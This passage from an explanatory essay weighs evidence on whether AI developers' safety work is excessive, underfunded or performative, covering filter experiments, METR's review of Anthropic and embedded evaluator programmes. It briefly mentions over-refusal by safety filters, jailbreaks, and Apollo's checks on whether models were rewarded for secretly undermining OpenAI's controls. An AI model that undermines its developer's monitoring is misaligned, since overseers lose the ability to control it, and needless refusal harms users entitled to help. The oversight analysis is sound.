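| Rival: harmful incidents per million sessions | 50 | 58 | +8 |
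| Heron: legitimate biology questions answered | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| Rival: legitimate biology questions answered | 81% | 83% | +2 points |

Anyone who looked only at Heron would blame the looser filter for six more incidents per million sessions. But the rival's rate rose by eight without any change to its filter, perhaps because a new jailbreak had spread. The estimated effect of loosening the filter is the difference between the two changes:

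(46 − 40) − (58 − 50) = −2

The same subtraction gives a gain of 10 percentage points in the share of legitimate questions answered. This would be good evidence that the old filter was excessive. If Heron's rate had instead risen to 60, the effect would have been 12 extra incidents per million sessions, and the developer would have had to decide whether the extra answers justified the extra incidents.

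Even these results would be less certain than they look. If each company had 10 million sessions in each period and chance were the only source of error, the true effect could still lie anywhere between a fall of about 11 incidents per million and a rise of about 7. The comparison also works only if the two companies' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check against earlier months. Criminals might switch from the rival to Heron once Heron's filter was looser. The rival's rate would then fall, and the comparison would overstate how much harm the change had added overall.

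A developer could give the looser filter to a random half of its own accounts, so that differences between companies wouldn't affect the comparison. This would be reasonable for questions about fireworks but reckless for help with starting a pandemic, because one success could be catastrophic. It would also be useless in the pandemic case, because such attacks are too rare to show up in the results. Experiments like this can show that a filter against common, minor harms is excessive, but developers have to rely on attack tests and expert judgment for rare and enormous harms.

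### Decisions, thresholds and budgets

The accusation that safety work is performative is mostly about how management responds when safety staff object. A developer could keep a register of every recommendation the staff made and what management did about it, but the overall acceptance rate would be misleading. Suppose a developer's safety staff made 40 recommendations in a year. Thirty asked for small changes, such as another paragraph in the system card, and management accepted them all. Ten asked to delay a release or remove a feature, and management accepted four. The developer could advertise an 85% acceptance rate, although it accepted only 40% of the requests to delay a release or remove a feature.

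Staff may also stop making recommendations they expect management to reject, so outsiders would need to interview them privately as well as read the register. The register should record whether anyone checked that a fix worked. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI said it had repaired a problem with the model's safeguards against hacking requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A safety finding had apparently led to a change, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own claim that the change was enough.

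Companies can also reach the answer they want by choosing a measurement after seeing the results. Suppose a company promises new safeguards once AI has doubled the speed of its research, and AI has exactly doubled it. If the company has five independent measures, each equally likely to come out too high or too low, there is a 97% chance that at least one will show less than a doubling. The company should therefore fix the threshold, the measure and the rule for handling uncertainty before the test.

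To test the claim that safety work is underfunded, auditors would have to use the same definition of safety spending for every developer and every year, and break the total down by problem. If a developer doubled its spending on monitoring and its monitors went from catching 60% of planted misbehaviour to catching 90%, the earlier budget was probably too small. If the rate didn't change, something other than money was limiting the work.

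### METR's review of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 outsiders checked a developer's claims against its internal records in unusual detail. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether the company's models were improving faster and how much AI was contributing. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and that METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

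Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and records of its spending on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. Mowshowitz quotes the full list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

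METR estimated that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. It relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up over the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 were 1.3 times or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

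Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Much safety research can't be graded that way.

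Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR's estimate. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. But people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

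The biggest weakness is that other researchers can't check most of the work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the missing material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a plausible reason to keep the details from competitors, but not from a government agency that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

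METR's second report is more revealing about safety promises. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described AI's boost to its research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it put its central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

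METR's review supports the view that commitments are weakly enforced. Anthropic both set the threshold and decided how to describe a borderline result, and the public learned how close the result was only because an outsider had read the private version. The review also counts somewhat against the view that Anthropic's safety work is just for show, since Anthropic invited the reviewers and let them publish this finding two weeks before it first sold shares. But METR didn't measure whether safety research was speeding up as much as capabilities, so the review can't show whether safety work is underfunded, though it makes that question more urgent.

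### The embedded evaluators

METR's review began before Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and McCandlish describes it as separate from that programme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first embedded evaluators on 15 October. OpenAI named its own a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | What it may see |
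|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Information for a narrow investigation |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Models' abilities and behaviour, including under attack | Less than METR, at an early stage |
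| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
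| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings | OpenAI | Problems that arise during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Evaluators' rights to publish matter as much as their access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will write two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding for being unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of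 its work an essential part of the agreement.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. The investigators who examined OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or missing important details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

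But OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-level" access that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve individual members of the assessors' teams.

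The restrictions on conversations make it especially hard to find out how often management overrules safety staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers at least learn that something is missing. METR is better placed to study this question at Anthropic, because it can report on the company's practices.

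Apollo will check whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for undermining its controls, whether models tried to do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would have revealed such attempts. If Apollo finds a serious weakness, OpenAI's response will be a good test of whether its safety work is performative. A quick and expensive fix would count against that view, and another release with the weakness still in place would support it.

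None of the announced assignments is about over-refusal or safety budgets, so they will produce little evidence on whether developers restrict users too much or spend too little on safety. Both companies also chose their own evaluators. The programmes provide no evidence about xAI and other developers that may be much less careful.

### What legally required audits could add

Auditors with legal powers could demand the same records from every large developer, including those that would never invite an evaluator. The most useful records would be complete incident logs with the number of agent-hours, registers of safety recommendations, and safety spending figures that all use the same definition. Auditors could also check that the model a company released was the one it had tested.

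Existing laws will soon provide a little of this evidence. From January 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state office to publish a yearly summary of the most serious AI incidents. The summary will be anonymous and combine all developers' reports, so readers won't be able to compare companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and evaluate their models itself, but it may keep much of what it learns confidential.

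The audits and embedded evaluators in Amodei's November proposals would need an act of Congress. Even if Congress passed one in 2027, regulators would have to write definitions and auditors would need to collect a first year of figures, so reliable year-to-year comparisons probably wouldn't exist before 2029.
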